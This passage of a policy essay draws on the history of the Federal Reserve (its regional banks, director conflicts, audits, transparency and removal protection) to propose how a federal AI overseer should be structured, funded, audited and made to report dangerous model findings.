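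The overseer will also have something like Biddle's power over credit. Suppose companies need its approval to release a model, and Congress cuts its budget. Reviews slow down, companies lose money with every week of delay, and they start asking Congress to restore the funds. Even if the cut really did cause the delay, it would look like blackmail, and staff would know that a longer delay might put more pressure on Congress. The overseer should therefore publish a plan, before any cut, that lists which reviews would continue and how long each should take. Outsiders could then compare the actual delays with the plan. It should also release test results on a fixed schedule, so nobody can accuse it of holding a frightening result until the week of a budget vote.

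Complaints of favoritism need an investigator who does not work for the overseer. Biddle's inquiries into his own branches convinced none of his doubters, and even an honest inquiry might not have done much better if he had run it. An inspector general at the supervising agency could investigate accusations that examiners had favored one laboratory or party, and publish the findings even when they were embarrassing.

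If the charter must come up for renewal, Congress should schedule the vote for an odd-numbered year, when there are no regular federal elections. The overseer's leaders would then not choose the date, so no candidate could persuade them to pick one that suited the candidate.

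## Regional structure and member banks in the Federal Reserve

After the Second Bank lost its federal charter in 1836, the United States had no central bank for 77 years. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 reversed several choices that had made the First and Second Banks easy to attack. It created a public board in Washington to supervise the system and regional Reserve Banks to do most of the daily work. Many commercial banks had opposed the First Bank as a competitor, but under the Act commercial banks became the Reserve Banks' members and customers.

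### The bankers' plan and the compromise

Congress returned to the subject after a banking panic in 1907. Nelson Aldrich, a Republican senator from Rhode Island, led the official inquiry and in 1911 proposed a National Reserve Association with 15 regional branches that would lend to member banks. He wanted to keep politicians out of it, so his plan gave bankers 39 of the 45 board seats. The president would appoint a governor and two deputies, but only from a list that the member banks supplied. The bill never got out of committee, as Jaremski and Wheelock (2024) recount in *Theodore Roosevelt, the Election of 1912, and the Founding of the Federal Reserve*.

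The Democratic platform of 1912 opposed "the so-called Aldrich bill" and any central bank. William Jennings Bryan, the populist who had run for president three times, wrote most of the platform. That year the House began hearings on whether a "money trust" of New York bankers had caused the panic of 1907, which made a central bank controlled by bankers even harder to defend.

Democrats won the presidency and both chambers that November, largely because Theodore Roosevelt's third-party campaign split the Republican vote. Jaremski and Wheelock calculate that President William Howard Taft would have won with 50.5% of the popular vote if all of Roosevelt's voters had chosen him, though some would surely have voted for someone else or stayed home. A Republican Congress would probably have passed something closer to Aldrich's plan or nothing, so the Republican split is part of the reason the Fed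 has a public board.

The Democrats then had to settle their own disagreement over central control. Carter Glass, the Virginia congressman who drafted the House bill, wanted 15 to 20 Reserve Banks, owned and controlled by local banks, with no central authority. President Woodrow Wilson and Bryan, now secretary of state, insisted on a federal board. Glass accepted the board but kept the regional banks, and member banks got the right to elect most of each Reserve Bank's directors. Wilson refused to give bankers seats on the federal board. Instead, they got a Federal Advisory Council, which can advise the board but has no vote.

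Only two Democrats voted against the final Federal Reserve Act, and 41 House Republicans and three Republican senators voted for it. A Standards Authority for Frontier AI whose founders chose its board would be more like Aldrich's plan than the act.

### Stock, votes and directors

Federally chartered banks must join the Federal Reserve, and state-chartered banks may choose to. Each member buys stock in its regional Reserve Bank in proportion to its size. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), a review by Congress's audit agency, the stock confers no ownership rights and members can't sell or trade it. Congress sets the dividend by law, and in 2015 it cut the dividend for large banks to help pay for highways. Because the stock has no market price, the Fed's charter gives members no windfall of the kind Jackson had attacked.

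The law sorts the member banks in each district into small, medium and large, and each group elects two directors of the district's Reserve Bank, with one vote per bank. A giant bank therefore has no more votes than any other large bank in its district, and it can't vote for the small banks' directors.

| Class of director | Seats | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Ties to banks | Vote on the Reserve Bank's president |
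|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Member banks | Member banks | May work for a member bank | Not since 2010 |
| B | 3 | Member banks | The public | Can't be an officer, director or employee of a bank | Yes |
| C | 3 | Federal Reserve Board | The public | Same limits as Class B, and can't own bank stock | Yes |

The Washington board picks each Reserve Bank's chair from its Class C directors and must approve its president. Directors don't take part in examining particular banks, but the presidents they choose help set national interest rates on the Federal Open Market Committee. New York's president always has a vote there, and the other eleven share four votes in rotation. Member banks therefore have an indirect say in national policy, much less than Aldrich would have given them but more than most critics of Wall Street wanted.

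### Thirty-seven cities, twelve banks

The Federal Reserve Act called for between eight and twelve Reserve Banks and left the choice of cities to a committee of Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, Agriculture Secretary David Houston and Comptroller of the Currency John Skelton Williams. Thirty-seven cities applied to host a bank, and the committee held hearings in 18 cities. It also polled 7,475 national banks by card, according to *Organization Of Federal Reserve System*, a textbook chapter from the period. On April 2, 1914, the committee chose Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Cleveland, Richmond, Atlanta, Chicago, St. Louis, Minneapolis, Kansas City, Dallas and San Francisco.

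Business groups in New Orleans, Baltimore, Pittsburgh, Denver and Omaha passed resolutions of protest, and the Senate demanded the committee's papers. H. Parker Willis, who had helped Glass with the act, later blamed politics. The Minneapolis Fed's *Locating Federal Reserve Districts and Headquarters Cities* quotes his remark that none of the early surveys "ever seriously considered" Richmond, and that Williams was known to be pushing for the city. Willis also questioned the choice of Cleveland.

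The economists Jaremski and Wheelock (2015) later tested the charge in *Banker Preferences, Interbank Connections, and the Enduring Structure of the Federal Reserve System* by comparing the applicant cities on bankers' votes, population, growth in banking and political connections. Doubling a city's first-choice votes raised its chance of winning by about 17 percentage points. The committee chose the city with the most votes in every district except Cleveland's, where Pittsburgh and Cincinnati both received more. A state's seats on the congressional banking committees also seemed to help its cities, but that effect disappears if New York, which was certain to get a bank, is left out.

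McAvoy (2006), in *How were the Federal Reserve Bank locations selected?*, also attributes the choice of locations more to economic traits and bankers' preferences than to Democratic Party politics. Binder and Spindel (2013), in *Monetary Politics*, disagree and argue that a range of political interests shaped the Democrats' choices.

The statistics can't fully settle whether bankers' votes or politics mattered more, because few cities applied and those with many banks also tended to have influential representatives. The committee also drew the districts, so where it put the lines could determine which city came first in a district. Willis alleged something close to this about Richmond. Still, bankers' votes predict details that a politician had little reason to care about, such as which Illinois counties went to Chicago and which to St. Louis. The votes probably mattered most, with politics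 deciding a few close cases.

The Fed's treatment of the cities that did not win a Reserve Bank may have mattered more for its survival. By 1920 it had opened branch offices in 15 of the 20 most popular of these cities, including Pittsburgh, Baltimore and New Orleans. Of the 1,847 counties for which Jaremski and Wheelock had votes, 84% were in a district with a Reserve Bank or branch in the city their bankers preferred. The two economists also speculate that the committee created the maximum of twelve districts to widen support and dilute the influence of big-city bankers, who wanted fewer districts.

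### Did the banks defend the Fed?

The map of Federal Reserve districts has barely changed since 1914, although much of the population has moved south and west. Missouri still has two Reserve Banks. This suggests that cities and their bankers can protect their Reserve Banks, but inertia could also explain it.

A 2010 fight over bank supervision is better evidence. The Senate's draft of a financial reform law would have left the Fed supervising only the largest bank holding companies. Reserve Bank presidents and community bankers campaigned to keep the smaller banks under the Fed, and the Senate passed an amendment to do so by a lopsided vote. Its sponsors, Texas Republican Kay Bailey Hutchison and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, each had a Reserve Bank in her state. The vote took place less than two years after the bailouts, when a defense led by Wall Street banks would have gone badly.

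Whether banks stayed in the Federal Reserve System depended on what membership cost them. In the 1970s members had to hold reserves that earned no interest, and high inflation made this expensive, so many left. Congress stopped the departures in 1980 by extending the reserve requirements to banks outside the system. A voluntary AI body that was losing members could not extend its requirements to nonmembers in this way.

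Binder and Spindel argue that the Fed's decentralized regional design at first left it unable to coordinate monetary policy, and that this contributed to the onset of the Great Depression. An AI overseer could gain support in Congress by placing testing centers in several states, but it would need a single standard to keep companies from choosing the most lenient center.

### The New York Fed's board in 2008

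Giving banks a role in the Fed won it defenders but also gave critics embarrassing facts. In January 2008 a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, who was still a Goldman director and shareholder, became chairman of the New York Fed's board as a Class C director representing the public. The rules allowed this because Goldman was an investment bank outside the Fed's supervision.

In September, during the financial crisis, Goldman became a bank holding company, which made him ineligible. The New York Fed asked Washington for a waiver, partly because it already had a vacancy on the board and expected to lose its president to the Treasury. Washington granted the waiver in January 2009. In the meantime he had acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan, and the officials deciding on the waiver did not know this. He resigned in May.

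Other directors' ties to financial firms raised similar questions. The head of Lehman Brothers was a Class B director, elected to represent the public, until he resigned shortly before Lehman's bankruptcy. The head of JPMorgan Chase was on the board while his bank used the Fed's emergency programs. GAO found that at least 18 current and former directors from nine Reserve Banks had ties to institutions that had borrowed from the Fed.

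GAO found no evidence that the Reserve Banks' boards had decided who got emergency loans or on what terms, and institutions with a director on a board borrowed on the same terms as others. That is a strong defense, but it took an official investigation to establish, while critics could make their case with just the list of directors. Senator Bernie Sanders used GAO's findings in *The Sanders Report on the GAO Audit on Major Conflicts of Interest at the Federal Reserve* (2011), which named the Goldman director, Stephen Friedman.

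Congress had already taken away Class A directors' vote on Reserve Bank presidents in 2010, which reduced the share of votes held by directors elected by member banks from six of nine to three of six. The change was modest because member banks still elect half the directors who choose the president. GAO also found that few banks voted in some districts, and that members typically elected candidates the Reserve Bank had already vetted. Member banks therefore had less control than the rules suggest, but the Reserve Banks helped choose their own directors.

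An AI overseer could easily repeat the Goldman problem. If its charter barred only employees of frontier developers from the public seats, an executive of a chipmaker or an investor in Anthropic could represent the public. The ban should cover anyone with a significant financial stake in a developer, and a director who later comes to have such a stake should leave at once.

### Who would defend an AI overseer?

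Member banks use the Fed every working day to move payments and can borrow from it during a financial panic. An AI overseer would need to provide a service its users would miss just as quickly.

Hospitals, banks and utilities are the closest match to the Fed's member banks because they operate all over the country. Few of them could test a frontier model themselves. They would gain if courts and their own regulators accepted the overseer's certificate as evidence that they had chosen a model carefully, and if the overseer warned them promptly about security flaws. But a hospital mostly wants to know whether a model reads scans correctly, which a test for weapons knowledge doesn't measure, so the overseer would also have to publish some results for users. They would also want new models soon, so they might defend the overseer's existence but press it to test less.

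Insurers would have more reason to want strict tests, because they pay when a test misses something. Insurance underwriters backed the creation of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s. To value an AI overseer, insurers would need incident reports that show how often models cause losses and how large those losses are. Without such data, an insurer can exclude AI from its policies. An insurer that had built a profitable business on the data would lose money if the overseer closed.

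Smaller developers are more likely to oppose the overseer at first, since they may see it as a club for Google and OpenAI. They would need free testing software, firm deadlines for decisions and an exemption for models well below the frontier. The Fed's separate elections for small, medium and large banks are appealing but hard to copy, because so few companies build frontier models that each group might have only one or two voters. Congress could instead let the many companies that build products on frontier models elect a director.

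A safety body can't protect jobs, which is what unions mainly want, but it could legally protect laboratory employees who report dangers. A board seat might also help, but the Fed has found such seats hard to fill. GAO reported that labor and consumer groups were less represented on Reserve Bank boards than other sectors. Reserve Bank officials explained that many candidates were politically active, which the Fed's rules restrict. An AI overseer that stayed out of politics would have the same difficulty, though unions could nominate engineers or economists who hold no union office.

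State attorneys general may be a federal AI overseer's most useful allies. They have their own lawyers and budgets, and most are elected. In May 2025, 40 of them from both parties urged Congress to reject a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. They would have good reason to defend an overseer that sent them test results and incident reports they could use in court, but they would probably oppose one that took away their cases.

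### The state laws and federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws that a federal overseer could build on.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
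| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check. A new federal overseer could start with those records and with state officials who know how to read them. State laws would also make weakening the overseer less rewarding, because OpenAI would still have to report an incident to California even if a president left the overseer's supervising agency without leaders.

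But this base is narrower than that of the Fed, whose twelve Reserve Banks gave both parties something to defend. All three states are large and run by Democrats, so a Republican majority in Congress would risk few of its own seats by overriding their laws.

Congress can override state laws through preemption, which supporters of a single national rulebook want it to do for AI. After the ban failed in 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, as Alvarez (2025) describes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. They backed away in December. Days later Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

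In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have allowed preemption of state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it worse than no law. The time limit would at least have helped the states, because companies would have needed a new law to extend their relief from state rules.

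Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws.

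A bill that overrode the state laws completely would endanger the overseer as well as the states. State officials would lose their role and most of their reason to help the overseer. Companies would have the single rulebook they wanted, whether or not anyone enforced it. If a later president then deprived the overseer of resources, no state could step in.

A floor avoids this, but somebody must still decide which law is stricter. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to say whether an annual audit is stricter than having federal evaluators inside the laboratory. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which is their main complaint.

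*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026) notes that Democrats may not get a federal floor, because Trump could veto it and his administration prefers light regulation. Reformers may have to give up some state power to get an overseer at all.

They could make that concession conditional. The federal law would override state rules only while the overseer was testing new models on schedule and publishing the results. If it stopped, the state laws would apply again, so companies that wanted one set of rules would have a reason to defend the overseer's budget. The condition has to be the testing itself, because otherwise the companies would have the same reason to defend an overseer that did nothing. Congress should also let someone outside the administration, such as GAO, certify each year that the tests took place.

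## How Congress holds the Federal Reserve to account

GAO could certify each year that an AI overseer had tested new models on schedule, but not that it had judged them well. It faces a similar limit at the Federal Reserve, where it can review how the Fed supervises banks but the law keeps it from evaluating decisions on interest rates. Members of Congress have fought for decades over that limit and over how much the Fed must explain. The Fed has usually gained power from these fights.

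### Blame, then more power

Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel argue in *The Myth of Independence* that the Fed is much less independent than people think, because Congress can rewrite the law that governs it. In the cycle they describe, an economic crisis leads Congress to blame the Fed and then reopen the Federal Reserve Act, often giving the Fed both more power and more duties to explain itself.

Congress has reasons to give the Fed more power even after the Fed fails. In a crisis, Congress needs somebody who can act faster than it can, and often no other agency has the expertise. Giving the Fed more responsibility for the economy also makes it easier for members to blame it for the next recession.

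In *Independence and accountability*, Binder and Spindel (2016) tested part of this using 879 bills on the Fed's powers and structure that 333 members of Congress introduced between 1947 and 2014. Members introduced more bills when unemployment was high, but inflation had no detectable effect. In 2011 and 2012, House Democrats who had won narrowly were more likely to sponsor such a bill than colleagues in safer seats. From 1973 to 2014, members also introduced more bills in the quarter after the Fed raised interest rates.

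Introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills die in committee, so these counts reflect members' wish to be seen complaining more than any danger to the Fed. The Fed's internal discussions are better evidence that it takes Congress into account. In 1996 its chair, Alan Greenspan, warned colleagues that they would have more problems than they expected if word of a 2% inflation target "gets out of this room". In January 2009 a later chair, Ben Bernanke, consulted Barney Frank, the Democrat who led the House committee overseeing the Fed. Frank opposed a target because announcing a goal for inflation but not for jobs would look callous in a recession. The Fed did not announce a target until 2012. Binder and Spindel concede that it is hard to generalize from one case, and nobody can know when the Fed would have acted if it could have ignored Congress.

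Reviewers have mostly accepted the book's history but disagreed about its lessons. Law & Liberty's *True Manipulators of the Fed Are on Capitol Hill* points out that scholars stopped believing the "myth" of independence long ago, although they had studied pressure from presidents much more than from Congress. Bünemann, in *Book notes*, finds the economics weaker than the history. Allen (2018), in *The Myth of Independence*, warns that the reforms can do harm, and thinks the limits Congress put on emergency lending after 2008 would make a repeat of that crisis far worse. The Cato Institute's reviewer worries instead that the Fed still has too much power and reveals too little.

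The theory may not apply to an AI overseer. Congress strengthens the Fed after a failure partly because it has no alternative. The 2010 law that expanded the Fed's powers also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a smaller regulator funded by fees from the firms it examined. Several of those firms had collapsed in 2008, and other agencies could take over the office's work. A new AI overseer that missed a disaster would be more like the thrift office than the Fed, especially since the June order already gives the National Security Agency a role in examining models.

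### What Congress demanded and what it gave

| Episode | Main demand | What the Fed's critics or allies got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking Act of 1935 | Stronger central control after the Depression | A more powerful board in Washington, without the Treasury secretary | A Treasury takeover |
| Accord of 1951 | Freedom to raise interest rates | An end to the Treasury's control over rates | Cheap borrowing for the Treasury |
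| Mandate of 1977 | Attention to unemployment | A legal duty to pursue maximum employment and stable prices | A binding 4% unemployment target |
| Audit law of 1978 | A full audit | GAO audits of bank supervision and payments | Audits of monetary policy |
| Protests of 1979–1982 | Lower interest rates | No new law; the Fed cut rates in 1982 | A legal limit on rates |
| Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | Names of borrowers and a full audit | Names, audits of lending programs, new limits on emergency loans | Audits of interest-rate decisions |

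The Fed's apparent independence after the 1935 reform did not last. In 1942 it agreed to hold the interest on government bonds at fixed levels to help pay for the war. It kept doing this for years after the war ended, which left it unable to fight inflation.

Congress did much to end that arrangement. In 1951 Senator Paul Douglas, an Illinois Democrat backed by a unanimous congressional study panel, introduced a bill to give the Fed complete control of monetary policy. Within days the administration announced an accord worded almost identically to the bill, Law & Liberty reports. An AI overseer in a dispute with the White House would need senators like Douglas, and it is more likely to have them if its leaders have spent years explaining their work to the Senate.

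Wright Patman, a populist Democrat from Texas, wanted to put the Fed back under the Treasury and the White House and make it ask Congress for money every year. When that proved hopeless, he instead introduced sixteen proposals to audit the Fed, eight of them in 1975. The Fed's press office fought back by trying to place "horror stories" about audits in major newspapers, according to the Cato Institute's account of the papers of Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair at the time.

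GAO helped find the compromise by offering, in *H.R. 2176, a Bill to Amend the Accounting and Auditing Act* (1977), to accept a ban on recommendations about the economic effects of the Fed's market operations. The 1978 law went further and barred GAO from auditing monetary policy decisions, dealings with foreign central banks, transactions directed by the Fed's rate-setting committee, and internal discussions of any of these. GAO later reported in *Federal Reserve* that the limits had hampered some work, including studies of how monetary policy affected housing, but that its auditors had found reasonable ways to cope.

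The 1977 mandate gave members of Congress a standard for judging the Fed, and a 1978 law required its leaders to report and testify to committees of both chambers twice a year. After Democrats wrote employment into the Fed's goals, they introduced fewer bills about the Fed, while Republicans introduced more. This suggests that an institution can calm some critics by making their main concern part of its job.

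Paul Volcker, who became chair in 1979, pushed interest rates to around 20% to stop inflation. Farmers drove tractors to the Fed's headquarters, and home builders whose customers could no longer afford mortgages mailed it pieces of lumber. Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, introduced a bill in 1982 to force rates down. Volcker had told colleagues in 1980 that they had "political support and understanding", but by 1982 he warned that if they got a decision wrong, "we are going to have legislation next year without a doubt." The Fed cut rates that year before Congress passed anything. Inflation had also fallen sharply, so we can't tell how much the threat of legislation influenced the Fed.

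The 2008 crisis shifted the debate to the Fed's secrecy. The Fed lent more than $1 trillion to financial firms and at first refused to name the borrowers, because it feared that depositors and investors would flee a firm they thought was weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* offers some support for this fear. When a federal lender published the names of banks it had helped during the Depression, depositors typically ran on them.

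In May 2010 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for an amendment by Bernie Sanders that required a one-time disclosure of the Fed's crisis loans. It then rejected, by 62 to 37, an amendment by the Louisiana Republican David Vitter that would have let the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit monetary policy. Under the final law, the Fed must publish details of ordinary loans to banks after two years and must tell congressional committees about any emergency loan within seven days. GAO may examine whether a lending program had sound controls or favored particular firms, but not whether the program was wise.

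Disclosure also created confusion. GAO's audit of the crisis loans included a table that seemed to show $16 trillion of lending, although outstanding loans never exceeded $1.6 trillion. GAO had added up every loan regardless of its length, so a bank that borrowed $1 billion overnight and renewed the loan every day for a year would have appeared to borrow $365 billion. An AI overseer could cause a similar scare by publishing how many dangerous answers a model gave without saying how many times testers had tried to get one.

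### Audit the Fed

Ron Paul, a Republican congressman from Texas, took up Patman's cause for nearly the opposite reason. Patman had wanted easier credit, while Paul feared inflation and wanted to abolish the Fed. The House passed Paul's audit bill by 327 to 98 in July 2012 and a similar bill by 333 to 92 in September 2014. A version by Paul's son, Senator Rand Paul, failed in January 2016, when the Senate's 53 to 44 vote to take it up fell short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster (Taylor, 2016, *Senate rejects Rand Paul’s ‘Audit the Fed’ legislation*).

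Some House members probably voted for the bill without wanting it to become law. In 2014, 106 Democrats and all but one of the Republicans who voted supported it. The bill had little chance of becoming law because the parties shared control of the government, so members could vote for it without worrying about the results. Binder and Spindel estimate that Democrats in close races were nearly 30 percentage points more likely to vote yes than Democrats in safe seats.

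The campaign's name is also misleading, because outside accountants already audit the Fed's financial statements every year, and GAO regularly reviews its other work. The bills would have removed the 1978 exclusions, so a member of Congress could have asked GAO whether a particular rate increase was a mistake. GAO could then have collected the internal records and published an opinion, but it could not have changed the rate.

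*Restoring Democratic Accountability to the Federal Reserve* (2016), from Senator Lee's office, argues for a full audit on the grounds that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate the value of money, but unelected officials now use it. There is also a good practical argument for an audit. Congress has no expert group whose job is to evaluate monetary policy, so members questioning the chair must rely heavily on the chair's own account. An audit would give them a second opinion, and the Fed could publish a reply if it disagreed.

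Bernanke argued the opposing case to a House committee in 2012 by describing a "nightmare scenario" in which the Fed raises rates by a quarter of a point, a member of Congress dislikes it, and GAO collects the transcripts and judges whether the decision was right. Officials who expected this might avoid unpopular decisions or stop speaking frankly in meetings. Members facing an election would also complain about rate increases far more often than cuts, because higher rates cause pain well before they reduce inflation.

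Bernanke objects mostly to the timing. The Fed already publishes full transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after five years. An audit after the same delay would put little pressure on current decisions, and the auditors would know how the earlier decisions had turned out. The House bills instead required a full audit within a year and set no waiting period for later audits.

### Has openness made people trust the Fed?

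The Fed once told the public very little. According to Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, it first issued a statement after a rate decision in February 1994, and it began releasing minutes and transcripts under pressure from Congress. The chair started holding regular press conferences in 2011, and in 2019 the Fed held public listening events around the country.

Confidence did not rise along with openness. In 2001, Gallup found that 74% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in Greenspan's handling of the economy. Jerome Powell and several other economic leaders each scored between 34% and 38% in a later Gallup report (Jones, 2023). Powell did better on a different question in December 2025, when 44% approved of the job he was doing, the highest rating among 13 national figures, according to Newser's *The Public Figure With Highest Approval May Be a Surprise* (2025). YouGov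 (2026) found in January that more Americans trusted Powell than President Trump to set interest rates.

The same years included a financial crisis and the inflation that began in 2021, so the long decline doesn't show that openness failed. Party loyalty matters as well. Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* found Republicans evenly divided on the Fed, at 41% favorable and 41% unfavorable, while Democrats were much more positive. WBHM's *A weird partisan pattern of trust in the Fed* describes a survey by three economists with a similar result. Publishing more minutes would do little about the possible explanations the article discusses, which include the recent inflation, growing Republican suspicion of experts and Trump's attacks on Powell.

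Few studies test directly whether openness raises trust. In a 2019 experiment, David Bholat and colleagues at the Bank of England found that people understood and trusted the Bank's messages more when a summary used plain language and related the economy to their own lives. This is stronger evidence for writing clearly than for publishing everything. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied how Fed officials changed their behavior in meetings after learning in 1993 that the transcripts would eventually be public. Less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also became more reluctant to disagree. The economists judged the overall effect beneficial.

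The Fed can also reverse much of this openness. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in May 2026, soon shortened the statement after each meeting and removed its hints about future rates. In October he announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would have no rate vote and probably no policy statement, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, notes that the law requires only four meetings a year, so Warsh did not need Congress's approval. Warsh reasonably argues that markets had come to rely too heavily on guidance. But an AI overseer's next leader might have worse reasons for saying less, so the statute should require the overseer to publish.

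### What an AI overseer should owe Congress

Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) found that only 9% of Americans expressed confidence in Congress and 20% in large technology companies. An overseer that explained itself only to Congress and those companies would persuade few people, so most of its reporting should be public.

The head of the overseer should testify twice a year to one committee in each chamber, and again within 30 days of any serious accident involving a model the overseer had approved. The statute should give this duty to whoever is running the body at the time, because a president could otherwise prevent the testimony by leaving the top post empty. In 2010 Congress required the Fed's new vice chair for supervision to testify twice a year, but the post was still empty in early 2017, so for years nobody was required to give that testimony.

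The overseer should give written reasons for each decision to pass, delay or block a model, covering what the testers tried, what they found and which statutory goal the decision served. Members who disagreed should be able to publish a dissent. The overseer should also write a page for readers who know nothing about machine learning, since the Bank of England's experiment suggests that plain summaries are the most likely way to gain public trust.

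Outside auditors should be free to judge the overseer's decisions, as GAO cannot do with the Fed's monetary policy. The case for protecting monetary policy depends on members of Congress being tempted to keep rates low before every election. A member might want the overseer to approve a model from a home-state laboratory, but a short delay before audits would prevent most of that interference. GAO could review any decision six months after it became final, but Congress could not order a review of a pending one. GAO would need to hire or borrow people who can run the tests themselves. Otherwise, it would have to take the overseer's word on the most important questions.

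Developers should have a right to appeal test results, as banks do with the Fed's examinations. A panel that did not include the original testers could hear the case within 30 days, and the developer could then go to the supervising agency and finally to court. But if only developers can appeal, testers will learn that they are challenged only when they block a model. State attorneys general and organizations that use the models should therefore be able to request a new test when they have evidence that the overseer passed a dangerous model.

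### A finding too dangerous to publish

Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can guide someone without scientific training through making a deadly virus. The full record of the test would be a set of instructions. But if the overseer blocks the model and says nothing, the developer's rivals may suspect the company got a private warning they would not have received, and the developer's supporters may suspect the danger is imaginary.

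A reporting schedule for an AI overseer might start from the rules for the Fed's emergency loans. The Fed must report to the committees within seven days of authorizing a loan and send updates every 30 days. It can ask that the first report go only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

| Deadline | Who receives information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The developer and the supervising agency | The full finding and an order to hold the release |
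| 7 days | Leaders of both parties on the two committees | The full finding, then updates every 30 days |
| 14 days | The public | The model's name, the general type of danger, its severity on a published scale and the date of the next decision |
| 60 days | GAO and outside scientists with security clearances | Access to repeat the test, after which they publish whether the evidence supports the finding |
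| 2 years | The public | The full record, except for parts that GAO agrees are still dangerous |

Including both parties' leaders matters because a president might classify the finding to hide a friendly company's failure. The senior minority members couldn't reveal the details, but they would know if the public notice was missing or false, and they could ask GAO to start its work early.

The developer would object to the public notice, as the Fed objected to naming borrowers, but the developer's case is weaker. A sound bank can fail if depositors believe a rumor and withdraw their money, whereas a model doesn't become more dangerous when customers lose faith in it. The notice could still move the developer's share price, so the overseer should release it to everyone at once after the markets close.

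If the model were already in public use, a notice could send people looking for the dangerous capability. The overseer should first order the developer to shut off access and warn companies that make custom DNA, so that they can screen for suspicious requests. It could delay the notice until it had done both, for up to perhaps 30 days. If people had already downloaded the model, nobody could recall it, so the warning to DNA companies would be the more useful step. Much of the record might then have to stay secret well beyond two years.

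GAO's scientists could keep the details confidential under rules like those in the U.S. Congress' *Federal Banking Agency Audit Act* (1978), which bars auditors from releasing information that identifies an open bank or a bank's customer. If the scientists fail to reproduce the result, the overseer should have to lift the hold or publish its reasons for keeping it, and the developer could take the scientists' statement to the appeals panel.

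## Who can fire the overseers

A developer that loses its appeal could still call the White House. If the president can dismiss the people who run an AI overseer, that call might get a finding overturned, even one that GAO's scientists had reproduced. Examiners who expect such a call may also soften their findings in advance.

Removal protection is a rule that the president can dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as misconduct. Congress used it for about ninety years to give regulators some independence from the White House. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In a separate case that day, it kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors. The FTC ruling would almost certainly apply to an AI overseer that could give orders to companies.

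### How the protection came and went

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but, apart from impeachment, not how those officials can be removed. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It reasoned that because presidents are responsible for carrying out the laws, they must be able to choose the people who do it.

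Congress had meanwhile given FTC commissioners seven-year terms and let presidents remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of them, William Humphrey, in 1933 without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court sided with the estate in 1935, reasoning that the FTC had no executive power and mainly helped Congress investigate and courts decide cases. Congress later created many more agencies with protected leaders.

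| Case | Official | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Myers* (1926) | Postmaster | 6–3 | President can fire at will |
| *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | FTC commissioner | 9–0 | Congress can require a cause |
| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) | Members of an accounting oversight board | 5–4 | Congress can't put one layer of protection on top of another |
| *Seila Law* (2020) | Sole director of the consumer finance bureau | 5–4 | President can fire at will |
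| *Wilcox* (2025 order) | Members of two employment boards | 6–3 | President can keep them out of office during their lawsuits |
| *Slaughter* (2026) | FTC commissioner | 6–3 | President can fire at will |
| *Cook* (2026) | Federal Reserve governor | 5–4 | President needs a cause and must let the governor answer it |

*Free Enterprise Fund* matters most for AI because it concerned a similar body. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a nonprofit corporation that inspects the firms that audit public companies. The SEC appoints its members, and Congress had let the SEC remove them only for good cause. Everyone in the case assumed that the SEC commissioners had the same protection from the president. The Court objected to the two layers of protection, so it struck down the board members' protection but left the board's powers alone. The SEC could then fire board members at will, and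 in 2021, a few months after Joe Biden became president, it removed the chairman. The board's nonprofit form did not protect it, because both sides agreed that it counted as part of the government.

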